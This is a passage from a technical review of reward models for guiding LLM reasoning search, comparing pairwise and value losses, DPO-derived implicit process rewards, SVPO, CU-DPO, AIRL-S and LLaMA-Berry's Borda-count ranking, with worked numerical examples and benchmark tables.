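| 2% | −0.0040 | +0.0014 | +0.0188 | +0.0813 | +0.2485 |
| 10% | −0.0007 | +0.0033 | +0.0157 | +0.0592 | +0.1978 |
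| 50% | −0.0001 | 0.0000 | +0.0002 | +0.0012 | +0.0045 |

In the 2 per cent row, the sign of the difference flips as the problem-only term grows, as the theory predicts. When that term is 0.25, the two methods are roughly level, since the difference of 0.0014 is within its margin of error.

In rows where both groups appear, value regression beats pairing by at most 0.004 when the model is well specified, but pairing can win by 0.25 when it is misspecified. Even in the 2 per cent row, about 30 of the 200 problems have sampled candidates from both groups, which is apparently enough for pairing to work. In the top row, the data never include both groups for the same problem, so differences contain no information about which group is better. Pairing then fails badly, whatever the size of the problem-only term.

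Someone training a reward model doesn't know which row and column of the table apply to them. Lee, Kim and colleagues therefore also minimised a weighted mixture of the two losses. They chose the weight by testing how well each mixture predicted differences on held-out problems. As long as both groups appeared in the data, the mixture did nearly as well as the better of the two methods throughout the table.

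Their next experiment used real language-model outputs. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote 1,000 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which ranged from general requests to mathematics and programming. Three existing reward models supplied the numerical rewards. The researchers trained linear scorers on Llama's internal representations of the responses to 800 prompts and evaluated them on the other 200. For each evaluation prompt, the scorer chose one of the 1,000 responses, and its regret was the difference in reward between that response and the highest-reward one.

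With 64 or more labelled responses per training prompt, value difference regression had clearly lower regret under all three reward models. With 512, its regret was 9.7, 13.0 and 24.0 per cent lower. These are the most reliable results for pairing on real outputs, with five random splits and narrow error margins, but the conditions differ from those of a reasoning search. A linear scorer with fixed features is more likely to be misspecified than a fully trained language model. The scorers also learned to imitate other reward models, whose scores may differ from the probability that an answer is correct. And rStar-Math normally sampled eight candidates per step, well below the 64 at which pairing consistently had lower regret.

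### Inside a search tree

In the response-selection experiment, each candidate is compared only with other candidates for the same prompt. Tree search also compares steps that follow different prefixes, but training on pairs that share a prefix does not determine the offset between scores for different prefixes. In the theory, $x$ then stands for the problem together with the prefix, so $b^*(x)$ includes how promising the prefix is.

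The rows in the table of two approaches could also represent two prefixes of one problem. The first prefix then has next steps with chances of 0.70 and 0.60, and the second has next steps with chances of 0.10 and 0. The difference is 0.10 for both prefixes, so a model that had learned only these differences could score the four steps 0.10, 0, 0.10 and 0. A beam search with room for two would then keep one step from each prefix, although both steps from the first are far better than either step from the second. MCTS compares neighbouring branches at each node by averaging scores from deeper in the tree, so it can make the same mistake. Regret as Lee, Kim and colleagues define it doesn't measure this loss, because it only compares candidates with the same $x$.

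rStar-Math has some protection. Its pairs of finished solutions cross from one prefix to another, and the limits of −1 and 1 give all scores a common range. The search results suggest that its scores are comparable enough across prefixes to be useful.

Lee, Kim and colleagues tested the whole chain in a small MCTS experiment. They collected 1,000 problems from the AMC 12 and AIME competitions and estimated step values from eight rollouts. They then trained either a linear scorer or a small neural network on top of a frozen 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The pairwise version used rStar-Math's Bradley–Terry loss instead of difference regression. They trained value regression on the same steps that appeared in the pairs, so this comparison isolates the effect of the loss better than Guan and colleagues' ablation did.

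On 100 test problems, the linear scorer solved 16 per cent with pairs and 15 per cent with values, while the small network solved 13 per cent with pairs and 10 per cent with values. The experiment is far too small to separate the methods, because these differences are one problem and three problems, from a single search run each. Even if the two small-network searches disagreed on only those three problems, chance would produce a split that one-sided a quarter of the time. The search was also very light, with two iterations per tree and four candidates per expansion.

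### Pairs that keep the size of the gap

A preference pair needn't discard the gap between two values. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MEDCOAST*, build the gap into the loss of a reward model for medical questions. They sample many solutions to each training question and merge similar steps that follow the same prefix, which gives a tree. Each node $k$ in the tree gets a value between 0 and 1,

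$$y(k) = \alpha\, C(k) + (1-\alpha)\, P(k).$$

$C(k)$ is the share of finished solutions below the node that are correct. $P(k)$ measures progress as the node's depth divided by the depth of the nearest correct solution below it, or 0 if there is none. The constant $\alpha$ sets the balance between $C(k)$ and $P(k)$.

Zhong and colleagues then compare nodes that share a parent. If the better node leads by $\Delta = y(k^+) - y(k^-)$ and the model's scores differ by $r$, the loss is

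$$L = -\sigma(\Delta)\ln\sigma(r) - \left(1-\sigma(\Delta)\right)\ln\left(1-\sigma(r)\right).$$

The ordinary Bradley–Terry loss treats the better node as a certain winner. Here its target probability of winning is $\sigma(\Delta)$, which is 0.51 for a gap of 0.05, 0.62 for a gap of 0.5 and 0.73 for the largest possible gap of 1. The loss is lowest when the score difference $r$ equals $\Delta$, so the model's scores should end up as far apart as the values. In this respect the method is close to value difference regression. At the start of training, when both scores are equal, the gradient that separates them is about ten times as large for a gap of 0.5 as for one of 0.05. A tiny gap that might be due to noise therefore has little effect, even without selecting the extreme steps and discarding the rest.

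However, the loss reproduces gaps in $y$, and $y$ only partly measures the chance of success. For example, one node at depth 2 might have a single correct solution among 100, at depth 4, while another node at depth 2 has 90 correct solutions among 100, all at depth 5. Their progress scores would be 0.50 and 0.40, so the first node looks better on that measure. Zhong and colleagues nevertheless found progress to be a stronger and more stable training signal than the share of correct solutions.

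A small reward model, trained on questions from four medical benchmarks, guided best-of-N and MCTS under a fixed budget of 4,096 tokens. The table gives average accuracy on multiple-choice questions, first for benchmarks that contributed training data and then for those that did not.

| Policy | Majority vote | Best-of-N | MCTS | Majority vote (new) | Best-of-N (new) | MCTS (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
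| Qwen3-8B | 54.9 | 57.7 | 57.5 | 53.7 | 60.1 | 60.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.3 | 53.0 | 48.3 | 50.1 | 55.4 | 53.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 35.9 | 44.5 | 48.3 | 37.4 | 54.8 | 56.7 |

The reward model helped Qwen and Gemma on both sets of benchmarks. With Llama, it improved on majority voting only on the new benchmarks, and MCTS lost nine points on the familiar ones. These figures are for complete systems, so they don't isolate the effect of the gap-based loss. Two larger medical reward models did no better with MCTS and Llama on the familiar benchmarks, scoring 47.2 and 46.4 per cent, which suggests that the loss function did not cause the drop.

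## Direct preference optimisation: the policy as its own reward model

In rStar-Math, one model writes the reasoning and another scores it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in 2023, applies the same Bradley–Terry loss to the policy itself. Instead of using a separate model's score, it scores a solution by how much training has raised or lowered the policy's probability of writing it.

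DPO trains a policy and does not by itself guide a search. But the trained policy can also serve as a reward model that scores a finished solution or a prefix by how much training changed its probability.

### From a penalised reward to a loss on pairs

When researchers train a language model by reinforcement learning, they usually reward good solutions and penalise the model for moving away from a reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally a copy of the model from before this training. For a problem $x$ with possible solutions $y$ and rewards $r(x,y)$, the policy $\pi$ should maximise

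$$\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)\;-\;\beta\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

The sum after $\beta$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalises this divergence.

To find the best policy, define

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

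The objective then equals $\beta\ln Z(x)$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence of $\pi$ from $\pi^*$. Since $Z(x)$ doesn't depend on $\pi$, the maximum is at $\pi=\pi^*$. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\ln Z(x).$$

Suppose correct solutions earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, $\beta$ is 1, and the reference policy solves a problem 20 per cent of the time. The best policy then solves it 40 per cent of the time. The log-ratio of the best policy to the reference is 0.70 for a correct solution and −0.30 for a wrong one. On an easier problem, which the reference solves 80 per cent of the time, the log-ratios are 0.14 and −0.86. The gap between correct and wrong solutions is 1 on both problems, but a correct solution to the easier problem scores lower because the reference was already likely to write one.

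Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible solution. DPO avoids this because Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same problem, and $\beta\ln Z(x)$ cancels. With $y^+$ for the preferred solution and $y^-$ for the other, the loss is

$$L=-\ln\sigma\!\left(\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right).$$

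### From solutions to prefixes

A language model's log-probability for a text is the sum of its log-probabilities for the tokens, so the log-ratio also splits into tokens. The natural score for a prefix is the sum so far,

$$s(y_{1:t})=\beta\sum_{i=1}^{t}\ln\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})}.$$

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, prove that this sum is tied to the scores of the finished solutions:

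$$s(y_{1:t})=\beta\ln\mathbb{E}\!\left[e^{s(y)/\beta}\right],$$

where the average is over the complete solutions $y$ that the reference policy would write from that prefix. The proof is short. The quantity $e^{s(y)/\beta}$ is the ratio of the two policies' probabilities for a whole solution. Averaging over the reference's continuations cancels its probability for the continuation, and the trained policy's probabilities for all continuations sum to 1. What remains is the ratio for the prefix.

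The identity holds for any two language models, even untrained ones. It guarantees that prefix scores are consistent with solution scores, but not that correct solutions score higher than incorrect ones.

If they do so perfectly, we can say what a prefix score means. For rewards of 1 and 0 and the ideal policy $\pi^*$, the score is

$$s=\beta\ln\!\left(1-p+p\,e^{1/\beta}\right)-\beta\ln Z(x),$$

where $p$ is the reference policy's chance of success from that prefix. With $\beta=0.05$, as in the experiments of Yuan, Li and colleagues, prefixes with success chances of 0.60, 0.55 and 0.10 score 0.974, 0.970 and 0.885 before we subtract the constant. The order is right, which is enough for best-of-N and beam search. The gaps are close to $\beta$ times the differences in $\ln p$, so UCT would need a much smaller exploration constant than it does with probabilities.

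In general, the score lies between the average reward of the continuations, which it approaches as $\beta$ grows, and the best reward among them, which it approaches as $\beta$ shrinks. Yuan, Li and colleagues suggest that this makes the score more accurate than rollout labels, because hard labels are too generous and soft labels too harsh when the policy rarely finds a correct solution. The bounds don't establish this, because with rewards of 1 and 0 the average reward is exactly the reference policy's chance of success, so any higher value is an overestimate for a search that uses that policy.

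Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, arrived at a similar reading by treating each token as an action in reinforcement learning. Let $V^*$ be the best achievable future reward after the KL penalty. At the optimum, adding token $a$ to text $u$, which gives $u'$, has the log-ratio

$$\beta\ln\frac{\pi^*(a\mid u)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid u)}=r(u,a)+V^*(u')-V^*(u).$$

If only the final answer earns a reward, the log-ratios up to any earlier point add up to the change in value since the start. To illustrate this, the researchers took a summary of a Reddit post about a job interview and changed the offer from 38k to 250k and the position from entry-level to management. The trained model's token scores singled out the altered words, although it had learned only from preferences between whole summaries. This example is encouraging, but it doesn't show how often the scores identify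 such changes.

The account assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, with a solution's reward equal to the sum of its token rewards. It also assumes that both solutions in a pair start from the same problem and that training reaches the optimum. *Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation* (2024) also assumes that the reward splits into token rewards, and adds that the quality of the preference data determines how well the token scores measure each token's contribution. In practice, the model sees a handful of solutions to each training problem and must generalise to all other solutions.

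### Two prefixes and the effect of length

The table gives the scores of two invented solution prefixes for the same problem, with $\beta=0.1$. Each ratio is the trained policy's probability for a step divided by the reference policy's.

| Prefix | Ratios of the steps | Sum | Average per step | Lowest step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 3 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| B | 2, ½, 2, 2, 2 | 0.21 | 0.04 | −0.07 |

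For A, the sum is $0.1\times(\ln 2+\ln 3)=0.18$. Suppose B's second step contains a mistake, and its last three steps only restate the problem in a style that training favoured. The sum still ranks B first, because those three steps add more to it than the mistake takes away. The average and the lowest step score both rank A first, but neither is the quantity in the identity above.

With perfect training, padding wouldn't raise a prefix's score, since it doesn't change the chance of success. In real training, the log-ratios also reflect changes in style, and small changes add up over many tokens. If a style change adds 0.01 per token to the log-ratio, a prefix that is 200 tokens longer scores 0.20 higher, which is about as much as A or B scored in total.

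The score tends to drift upward with length when the trained policy generates the candidates, because the average log-ratio per token is then a KL divergence, which can't be negative. If the reference policy generates them, the average is minus a KL divergence, so the score tends to drift downward.

### The score in search

Rafailov and colleagues show that searching for the highest reward, minus a penalty for departing from the reference model, is equivalent to searching for the most probable text under the optimal policy. They tested this with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model trained by DPO to summarise Reddit posts. On 256 test posts, with GPT-4 as judge, beam search with five beams raised the model's win rate against the human-preferred summaries by 10 to 15 per cent. With more beams, the summaries became far longer and the win rate fell, which they interpret as over-optimisation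 of the learned reward. A post has no single correct summary, so this is only indirect evidence about reasoning.

Yuan, Li and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to sample eight solutions to each of 33,000 mathematics problems. They marked each solution by its final answer and trained the same model on these labels with several losses, always using the log-ratio as the reward. The result is an implicit process reward model, because it scores steps but was trained without step labels. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the term more broadly for any method that infers step rewards from weaker signals, such as outcomes or the model's own evaluations.

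The researchers used DPO and noise contrastive alignment (NCA) to train models on pairs of one correct and one wrong solution, and used cross-entropy and KTO, a loss based on prospect theory, to train models on single solutions. As a baseline, they trained a step classifier on Math-Shepherd's rollout labels for the same solutions. The table shows best-of-64 accuracy on MATH500 for solutions from three policies, where a solution's score is its lowest step score. The last column gives the accuracy of the trained scorer when it solves the problems itself.

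| Scorer | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B | Scorer as solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (one sample) | 9.6 | 44.6 | 63.2 | |
| Llama-3.1-8B before training | 18.4 | 52.2 | 71.0 | 45.2 |
| Rollout step labels | 26.8 | 52.8 | 68.8 | |
| KTO | 18.6 | 50.8 | 67.2 | 46.6 |
| Cross-entropy | 28.0 | 53.0 | 67.2 | 28.6 |
| NCA | 28.0 | 55.2 | 71.6 | 35.6 |
| DPO | 28.8 | 57.0 | 72.2 | 25.8 |

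DPO performed best throughout, scoring two to four points higher than the step classifier. It also took much less computation, since generating the rollout labels and training on them took about 39 times as much as training the implicit model with cross-entropy. Further training on the rollout labels did not improve the DPO scorer.

Part of this performance did not come from DPO. The Llama model without DPO training, scoring solutions by its own log-probabilities, was within 1.2 points of the DPO model on the 70-billion-parameter policy's solutions. DPO added much more for Mistral, where it beat the model without DPO training by 10.4 points. Using only the DPO model's log-probability as the score at search time, without the reference policy, gave 27.8, 57.6 and 73.2 for the three policies. Scoring then needs one model instead of two. These results also suggest that the exact log-ratio in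 the theory matters less than one would expect.

DPO produced the best scorer but the worst solver, with solving accuracy falling from 45.2 to 25.8 per cent (last column), while KTO produced the best solver and the worst scorer. The DPO model is therefore better used here to select solutions written by another model.

### When correct solutions become less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between two log-ratios, so it can fall while the correct solution becomes less probable. Suppose training halves the probability of the correct solution and divides the probability of the wrong one by 1,000. With $\beta=0.1$, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.43. The lost probability moves to other solutions, which may be right or wrong.

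Researchers have often seen the probability of preferred solutions fall in this way, and Rafailov and colleagues argue that we should expect this. The log-ratio averaged over text from the reference policy is minus a KL divergence, so it becomes negative when the policy moves away from the reference. DPO users often fine-tune the reference on the preferred solutions first. If the reference has learned to reproduce those solutions, their probability must fall on average during DPO.

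This argument explains why the average log-ratio falls, but correct solutions need not become less likely if the reference also produces wrong ones. In the earlier example, where the reference solved 20 per cent of attempts, the ideal policy had a log-ratio of 0.70 for correct solutions and −0.30 for wrong ones. The average over the reference's solutions is about −0.10, although every correct solution became more likely. With rewards of 1 and 0, correct solutions never have a negative log-ratio under an ideal policy. Negative values on correct solutions therefore suggest that training has produced a different policy from the ideal one.

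Yuan, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing LLM Reasoning Generalists with Preference Trees*, found such values when they trained Eurus, a family of models for mathematics, programming and logic. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version on correct solutions, then trained it further with DPO, KTO or NCA on 220,000 reasoning pairs and 340,000 general preference pairs. The implicit rewards of the preferred solutions fell below zero under DPO, whereas they rose and stayed positive under KTO and NCA. All three methods widened the gap between the rewards of preferred and rejected solutions.

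The average score over twelve tests was 46.5 before preference training, 44.5 after DPO, 48.8 after KTO and 48.1 after NCA. On MATH, DPO lowered accuracy from 32.6 to 28.3 per cent, while KTO raised it to 33.2 and NCA to 34.2. DPO failed altogether on the 70-billion-parameter model because the rewards fell without limit. Yuan, Cui and colleagues point out that the three methods rank in the same order by the final rewards of the preferred solutions as by average score. Three methods are too few to show that the rewards caused the difference. DPO did raise the score on mathematics problems solved over several turns of interaction, from 28.4 to 32.4.

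Lin and Han (2026), in *Surgical Post-Training*, provide a cleaner comparison because they changed only the loss. They collected wrong solutions from Qwen3-8B, had Gemini 2.5 Pro correct them with as few edits as possible, and trained Qwen on about 4,000 pairs. One alternative to DPO was binary cross-entropy with the implicit reward $s$ as the log-odds of being correct:

$$L=-\ln\sigma\big(s(y^+)\big)-\ln\sigma\big(-s(y^-)\big).$$

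This loss pushes the correct solution's score above zero and the wrong solution's score below zero, as in the ideal policy. Another version, binary classifier optimisation, moves the boundary from zero to a running average of the rewards. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, on two other reasoning tests (science questions and the game Connect Four) and on IFEval, a test of following instructions.

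| Training | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8 | 29.9 | 83.0 |
| DPO | 46.9 | 40.4 | 84.7 |
| Binary cross-entropy | 51.5 | 40.3 | 85.8 |
| Binary, moving boundary | 52.1 | 41.4 | 84.8 |
| Correct solutions only | 45.3 | 42.2 | 83.7 |

DPO barely changed mathematics scores, while the binary losses improved them by about five points. During DPO, the reward of the correct solutions stopped rising while that of the wrong ones fell steeply. In other areas, DPO did about as well as the binary losses. Training only on the correct solutions, with the same kind of reward, didn't improve mathematics scores. It also made the wrong solutions more likely, because they share most of their text with the correct ones.

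Lin and Han interpret the moving boundary as a stand-in for $\beta\ln Z(x)$, the term that DPO cancels. It can only be a rough approximation, because $Z(x)$ varies with the difficulty of each problem, while the running average is the same for all of them.

An absolute loss doesn't always produce a better solver either. When Yuan, Li and colleagues trained Llama with cross-entropy on the same kind of reward, its accuracy fell from 45.2 to 28.6 per cent. Their result may differ from Lin and Han's partly because they used independently sampled solutions, whereas Lin and Han used pairs that were nearly identical except at the mistake.

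A fall in the probability of correct solutions need not harm a search. If the log-ratios of all solutions to a problem fall by the same amount, their ranking is unchanged. That is how DPO could ruin Llama as a solver and still make it the best scorer. The fall matters when one model has to both generate and score solutions, or when it accumulates over tokens so that long correct solutions score below short ones.

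Yuan, Cui and colleagues applied the lesson to an ordinary reward model with its own output. Their loss adds the two binary terms above to the Bradley–Terry term. A model trained with the combined loss scored 87.0 on the reasoning part of RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, compared with 77.5 for the Bradley–Terry term alone and 84.2 for the binary terms alone.

### Step-level pairs with an explicit value

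Pairs of complete solutions don't show where the wrong one failed. SVPO, the method in *Step-level Value Preference Optimization for Mathematical Reasoning*, applies DPO to two next steps from the same prefix, using search values to choose the better one. It also gives the policy a second output, a single linear layer that estimates a value $v$ between −1 and 1 for each prefix. If $\Delta s$ and $\Delta v$ are the gaps between the better and the worse step in implicit reward and explicit value, the loss is

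$$L=-\ln\sigma(\Delta s)+\max(0,\gamma-\Delta v)+(\Delta s-\Delta v)^2.$$

The terms train the policy on the pair, push the explicit values at least $\gamma$ apart, and keep the two gaps similar. In the last term, $\Delta v$ is a fixed target, so that term updates only the policy. Before this stage, the value output learns to predict the search values themselves using a squared-error loss.

The researchers ran the search on 15,000 training questions with a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeekMath model that can execute Python. Without search at test time, DPO on whole solutions raised accuracy on MATH only from 56.9 to 57.1 per cent, while SVPO reached 59.5. Removing the term that links the two gaps lowered SVPO's accuracy to 58.3.

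The explicit value then guided a beam search with five candidate steps per prefix. Accuracy rose to 64.4 per cent when the search kept one prefix per round and 67.2 per cent when it kept three. To test what the squared-error training contributed, the researchers also trained the value output on pairs alone. With that version, widening the beam from one prefix to three lowered accuracy on the 2023 Gaokao (Chinese university entrance exam) problems from 52.2 to 45.7 per cent. With the full training, the wider beam raised accuracy from 54.6 to 55.3 per cent.

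This would be expected, because pairwise training leaves the scores under each prefix free to shift by a constant. A search that keeps three prefixes has to compare steps under different prefixes, but the training pairs only contained steps under the same prefix. Training with squared error on the search values puts the scores for all prefixes on one scale.

### Graded utilities

Mohsin, Umer and Fox (2026), in *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization*, object to a different loss of information, in which a solution with one arithmetic slip gets the same "rejected" label as a hopeless one. Their method, CU-DPO, has a language model grade each solution from 0 to 1 for correctness, efficiency and coherence. A mostly sound solution with a small error might get 0.5 and a fundamentally flawed one 0.2.

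They prove that at the optimum the implicit reward equals this utility plus a constant for each problem. The proof assumes that solution A beats solution B with probability $\sigma(U_A-U_B)$, where $U$ is the utility. For utilities of 0.5 and 0.2, the better solution should therefore win only 57 per cent of the time. But CU-DPO always marks the solution with the higher utility as the winner. With such pairs, the ordinary DPO loss keeps falling as the gap in implicit reward grows, whatever the difference in utility. MEDCOAST's loss, which uses $\sigma(\Delta)$ as the target, fits the theorem better. Mohsin and colleagues report a nearly linear relation between learned rewards and utilities ($R^2=0.97$), but a high $R^2$ does not show that the slope is 1, as the theorem requires.

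CU-DPO first trains a model to recognise which of eight strategies, such as working backwards, suits a problem, and then to carry out a chosen strategy well. Training on 450 problems raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model from 64.2 to 69.8 per cent on DeepMath and from 42.1 to 48.7 on HARDMath2. On HumanEval, a programming benchmark, the same base model scored 74.3 per cent without further training, 76.1 with ordinary DPO and 79.2 with CU-DPO. With one attempt per problem, the CU-DPO model scored almost as high as the base model did with best-of-8, which reached 79.8.

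These gains reflect the combined effect of graded labels, strategy training and solutions that the model has revised. On held-out preferences, CU-DPO beat ordinary DPO by 2.5 points with all the data but lost by 1.2 points with a quarter of it. The experiments show that graded labels can help train a policy, but not that these labels give a better search score, because no experiment used the log-ratio to guide a search.

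### Implicit against explicit scores

An explicit reward model has an added output layer that computes a score from the network's internal representation of the text. An implicit one computes its score from the probabilities the network assigns to particular words. If training makes "so $x=5$" more likely at some point, it must make other continuations less likely there, including "hence the solution is 5". An explicit score can rise for both, because the two phrasings have similar internal representations. This suggests that implicit scores generalise worse to new wording.

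The SVPO experiments fit this expectation. The researchers built new preference pairs from 400 test questions and checked how often the implicit reward and the explicit value scored the better step higher. The implicit reward was highly accurate on the training pairs but poor on the new ones. The explicit value generalised better, even when trained only on pairs. The comparison is fairly direct because both shared one network and one set of training questions, but their loss functions differed and the test covered only one base model.

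In the best-of-64 results of Yuan, Li and colleagues, by contrast, implicit scores trained with DPO beat an explicit step classifier. But the classifier learned from noisy rollout labels while the implicit model learned from known outcomes, so the labels may explain the difference. They also trained and tested only on mathematics problems, which might not have revealed a weakness with unfamiliar wording. For scoring one narrow kind of problem, the implicit form seems to need few resources and work well enough. The case for an explicit output is stronger when the solutions will come from other models that word them differently.

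### A reward learned alongside the policy

PRIME (2025) uses implicit process rewards during reinforcement learning, computing each token's reward from the log-ratio of the probabilities two language models assign to it. Jin, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Your Reward Function for RL is Your Best PRM for Search*, object that such a reward depends on the policy and is unsuitable for training new policies or searching with other models. Their method, AIRL-S, trains a separate reward network during reinforcement learning and then uses it to guide search.

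AIRL-S stores correct solutions, mostly the policy's own, and trains the network to tell their steps from steps the policy is writing now. For a step $c$ after a prefix $u$, the network computes a score $f$, and the estimated probability that the step comes from a stored solution is

$$D=\frac{e^{f(u,c)}}{e^{f(u,c)}+\pi(c\mid u)}.$$

The reward is the log-odds, $\ln\frac{D}{1-D}$, and the policy trains on a mixture of this reward and the correctness of its final answers. Like the methods of Yuan, Li and colleagues, this one needs outcome labels but no step labels.

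Jin and colleagues describe the reward as independent of the policy. By their formula, though, the log-odds work out to

$$\ln\frac{D}{1-D}=f(u,c)-\ln\pi(c\mid u),$$

so the policy's probability is still part of the score. It enters with the opposite sign from DPO's log-ratio: for a given $f$, a step that the policy finds likely gets a lower reward.

The ideal value of this reward has a simple meaning. Suppose the stored solutions are exactly the correct solutions of the current policy. A perfect network then returns the log of how much more common the prefix, including the new step, is among correct solutions than among all solutions. By Bayes' rule, this is

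$$\ln\frac{P(\text{prefix}\mid\text{correct})}{P(\text{prefix})}=\ln P(\text{correct}\mid\text{prefix})-\ln P(\text{correct}).$$

The score is the log of the prefix's chance of success, minus a constant for the problem. DPO's ideal prefix score was also close to a multiple of $\ln p$ for small $\beta$, but with $p$ measured for the reference policy. AIRL-S targets the policy being trained, which is better if that policy will run the search. In practice, the store also contains solutions from earlier versions of the policy, so the score matches the current policy only approximately.

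Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with each method under the same settings and used each reward model to select among 64 solutions from its own policy.

| Method | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH500 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRIME, one solution | 16.7 | 55.4 | 78.4 | 50.2 |
| PRIME, best of 64 | 20.0 | 62.7 | 84.2 | 55.6 |
| AIRL-S, one solution | 26.7 | 59.0 | 80.2 | 55.3 |
| AIRL-S, best of 64 | 30.0 | 67.5 | 86.4 | 61.3 |

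AIRL-S finished 5.7 points ahead of PRIME, but it was already 5.1 points ahead before any search. Selection added 5.4 points for PRIME and 6.0 for AIRL-S, so AIRL-S's separately learned reward was hardly better than PRIME's at choosing solutions from its own policy, though it clearly helped to train a better policy.

Another experiment kept the policies fixed and changed only the reward model. Across four policies and the same three benchmarks, AIRL-S beat EurusPRM-Stage2, an implicit process reward model, by an average of 1.4 points, and a Math-Shepherd model by 2.4. The three models had different training data, so this small lead can't be attributed to the explicit output alone. How the scores were combined also mattered. Of the five rules Jin and colleagues tried on MATH500, picking the single highest-scoring solution worked worst, and pooling votes from solutions with the same answer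 worked best.

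## LLaMA-Berry: comparisons assembled into a ranking

The methods so far use pairs only for training and score one candidate at a time during the search. *LLaMA-Berry* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) also compares candidates during the search. Its reward model takes two solutions to the same problem and predicts which is better. The system combines many of these predictions into a ranking and uses a solution's place in the ranking as its value in a Monte Carlo tree search.

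### A tree of finished solutions

Each node of the tree is a complete solution with a final answer, so the task, as Wei and colleagues observe in their survey, is to find the best node rather than the best path through the tree. To extend a node, the policy, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, writes a critique of the solution and then revises the solution in response. In one example, a runner who takes 40 seconds over the 400-metre hurdles improves by 10 per cent. The first solution adds 4 seconds and answers 44, but the revision subtracts them and answers 36.

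An earlier method, MCTSr, also searched over rewritten solutions but had the policy grade them itself, whereas LLaMA-Berry uses a separately trained judge. According to The Decoder's *AI that defeated humans at Go could now help language models master mathematics*, eight iterations of MCTSr raised the success rate on AIME problems from 2.36 to 11.79 per cent.

When each node is a finished solution, its value should measure the chance that rewriting it will produce a correct solution, because the search uses that value to decide which solution to rewrite. Rewriting a correct solution gains nothing, so a wrong one with a single obvious slip is a better choice. LLaMA-Berry's values instead mostly measure how good a solution is now.

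The search chooses nodes by the UCT rule, with an exploration constant of 1.4. It stops rewriting a solution once that solution has two children and at least one of them has a higher value than its parent.

### A judge that answers yes or no

The judge is a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. Given a problem and two solutions, it answers "Yes" or "No" to the question of whether the first solution is better than the second. The probabilities it assigns to these words give an estimate of $P(a_1 \succ a_2)$, the probability that the first solution is better.

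Zhang, Wu and colleagues trained the judge with DPO on 7.8 million examples, in which the preferred text is the correct one of the two words. For some examples, they assembled solutions from PRM800K steps with different human grades. The solution whose last step has the higher grade wins, and the grades of the earlier steps break ties. The other examples come from OpenMathInstruct-1, whose solutions are marked by their final answers, and here a correct solution beats a wrong one. "Better" therefore refers partly to the soundness of the steps and partly to the correctness of the answer.

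LLaMA-Berry writes the judge's probability in the Bradley–Terry form, which rules out cycles. But the judge takes both solutions as input together, and its outputs need not be consistent with a single score for each solution, so it can rank A above B, B above C and C above A. It can also output "Yes" for both orderings of the same two solutions.

### From comparisons to ranks

The researchers call their way of combining the comparisons the Enhanced Borda Count. It has five steps:

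1. Win matrix. Set $M[i,j]=1$ if $P(a_i \succ a_j)\ge 0.5$, and 0 otherwise.
2. Transitive closure. If $i$ beats $k$ and $k$ beats $j$, record that $i$ beats $j$. Repeat until nothing changes, and call the result $C$.
3. Borda count. Count how many solutions each one beats in $C$, and rank them by this number.
4. Tie-break. If $i$ and $j$ have equal counts, put $i$ ahead when $P(a_i \succ a_j) > P(a_j \succ a_i)$.
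5. Quantile. Convert the rank of each solution $v$ among the $n$ solutions so far into a value between 0 and 1:

$$Q_g(v) = 1 - \frac{\text{rank}(v)-1}{n-1}.$$

The closure is useful when some comparisons are missing. If the judge has found that a beats b and b beats c, the closure adds that a beats c without another model call. That may be its purpose, since the paper's pseudocode allows for missing entries. But in the main description, the judge compares every pair of solutions, so the closure changes nothing if those comparisons are consistent. If they aren't, it can only add wins that contradict comparisons the judge has already made, which leaves two solutions beating each other.

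### One mistake among four solutions

Suppose the true order of four solutions, from best to worst, is a, b, c, d, and the judge gets every comparison right except that it ranks d above a.

| Solution | Beats | Plain Borda count | Count after closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | b, c | 2 | 3 |
| b | c, d | 2 | 3 |
| c | d | 1 | 3 |
| d | a | 1 | 3 |

The plain count still puts a and b ahead of c and d, and direct comparisons then settle both ties correctly, because a beats b and c beats d. But the closure follows the chain from d to a, b, c and back to d, so every solution beats every other. The counts are therefore all equal, and the tie-break determines the whole ranking.

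The tie-break uses the same probabilities that produced the cycle. In each of the orders a-b-c-d, b-c-d-a, c-d-a-b and d-a-b-c, every solution beats the one after it, so a sorting program that compares only adjacent solutions would accept any of them. The best solution could be ranked anywhere from first to last, depending on the sorting algorithm and the input order.

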